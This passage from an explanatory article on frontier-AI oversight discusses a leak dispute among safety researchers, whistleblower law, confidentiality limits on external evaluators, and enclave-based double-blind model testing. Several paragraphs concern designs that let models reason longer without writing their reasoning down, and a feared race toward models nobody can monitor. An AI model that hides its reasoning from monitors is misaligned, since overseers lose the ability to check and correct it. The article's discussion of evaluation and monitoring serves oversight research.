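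The outsider was Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, who helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. Over the summer he had drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that let models reason longer without writing their reasoning down. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI and says he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI had authorised the two to talk. Greenblatt denies having leaked anything to The Information.

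The published evidence does not show whether any of the three researchers leaked the information. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without confirming the secret, but withholding it would leave the researchers unable to answer a specific charge. Either way, the case has probably made it harder for evaluators to learn from staff. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to set clear rules on what employees can tell auditors.

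California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect them when they talk to an outside evaluator or a journalist.

### Inspection without publication

Companies have good reason to worry about evaluators who visit several laboratories. An evaluator who has seen how Anthropic solved a problem cannot forget it when she talks to engineers at OpenAI. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk, but it would also prevent the best comparison for showing which laboratory is ahead.

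Sharing a secret with evaluators adds more risk when fewer people already know it. With the same invented 1% yearly chance of a leak per person as before, telling six evaluators raises the chance of a leak from 26% to 30% if 30 employees know the method, but barely changes it if 500 do. It therefore makes sense to withhold a few closely held methods from evaluators, but much less sense to withhold what hundreds of engineers discuss every day.

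Evaluators can also reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only some of its staff can see. This helps most against careless conversation, which is probably how a method simple enough to state in one sentence would leak.

An evaluator's report could help a laboratory's rivals even without revealing its methods. If an evaluator announced that one laboratory had trained its newest model with a fifth of its rivals' compute, the rivals would know there was a method to look for. OpenAI's o1 showed how useful such a hint can be. Hints would be most valuable for methods that only make training cheaper, because the models themselves show no sign of them. Publishing each model's training compute would therefore help outsiders measure hidden leads, but it would also shorten some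 of them.

A shorter lead is not necessarily good for safety. Pachocki worried that reports about Astra could start a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If an evaluator confirmed that a less transparent design worked well, competitors might adopt it. But if outsiders are not allowed to examine architectures, a company could adopt such a design and nobody else would be able to object. One compromise would be to let an evaluator check a single property, such as how much computation a model can do before it has to write something down, and report confidentially whether the model exceeds an agreed limit.

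AI Frontiers proposes that the American government require companies to tell it about their most capable internal systems and how they use and protect them. It also suggests testing models earlier in development through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body whose work with companies is currently voluntary. Officials could then learn about a hidden model without revealing it to the developer's rivals. This seems more promising than publication, but an agency holding every laboratory's secrets would be a better target for spies than any one laboratory, so it should collect no more than it needs. Officials could largely judge who is ahead from a compute total and a few test results, which would be far less useful to a thief than a training recipe.

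Technology can reduce the need for trust. Google DeepMind (August 2026) described an evaluation in which the testers could not see the model's weights and the company could not see their questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that both sides approved the code before the encrypted weights and questions entered a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operator. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, one of the two testers, then decrypted and graded the answers from its own run. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the enclaves ran on Google's cloud.

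The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that was already public, so Google was not risking its most valuable secrets. The pilot also tested only the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that finding hidden risks requires looking inside a model as well. Even that access would reveal little about how the developer trained the model.

The same technique could perhaps check compute. A regulator and a developer could agree on a program that adds up the operations in the training records and reports only whether the total exceeds a limit. The enclave would show that nobody had altered the program, but not that the records were complete. One assurance an evaluator may need, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), is that what the developer provides is accurate and reliable. An inspector could compare the compute records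 with electricity bills and chip contracts, which are harder to falsify, but would have no similar way to check a company's claim that it had described all its important methods.
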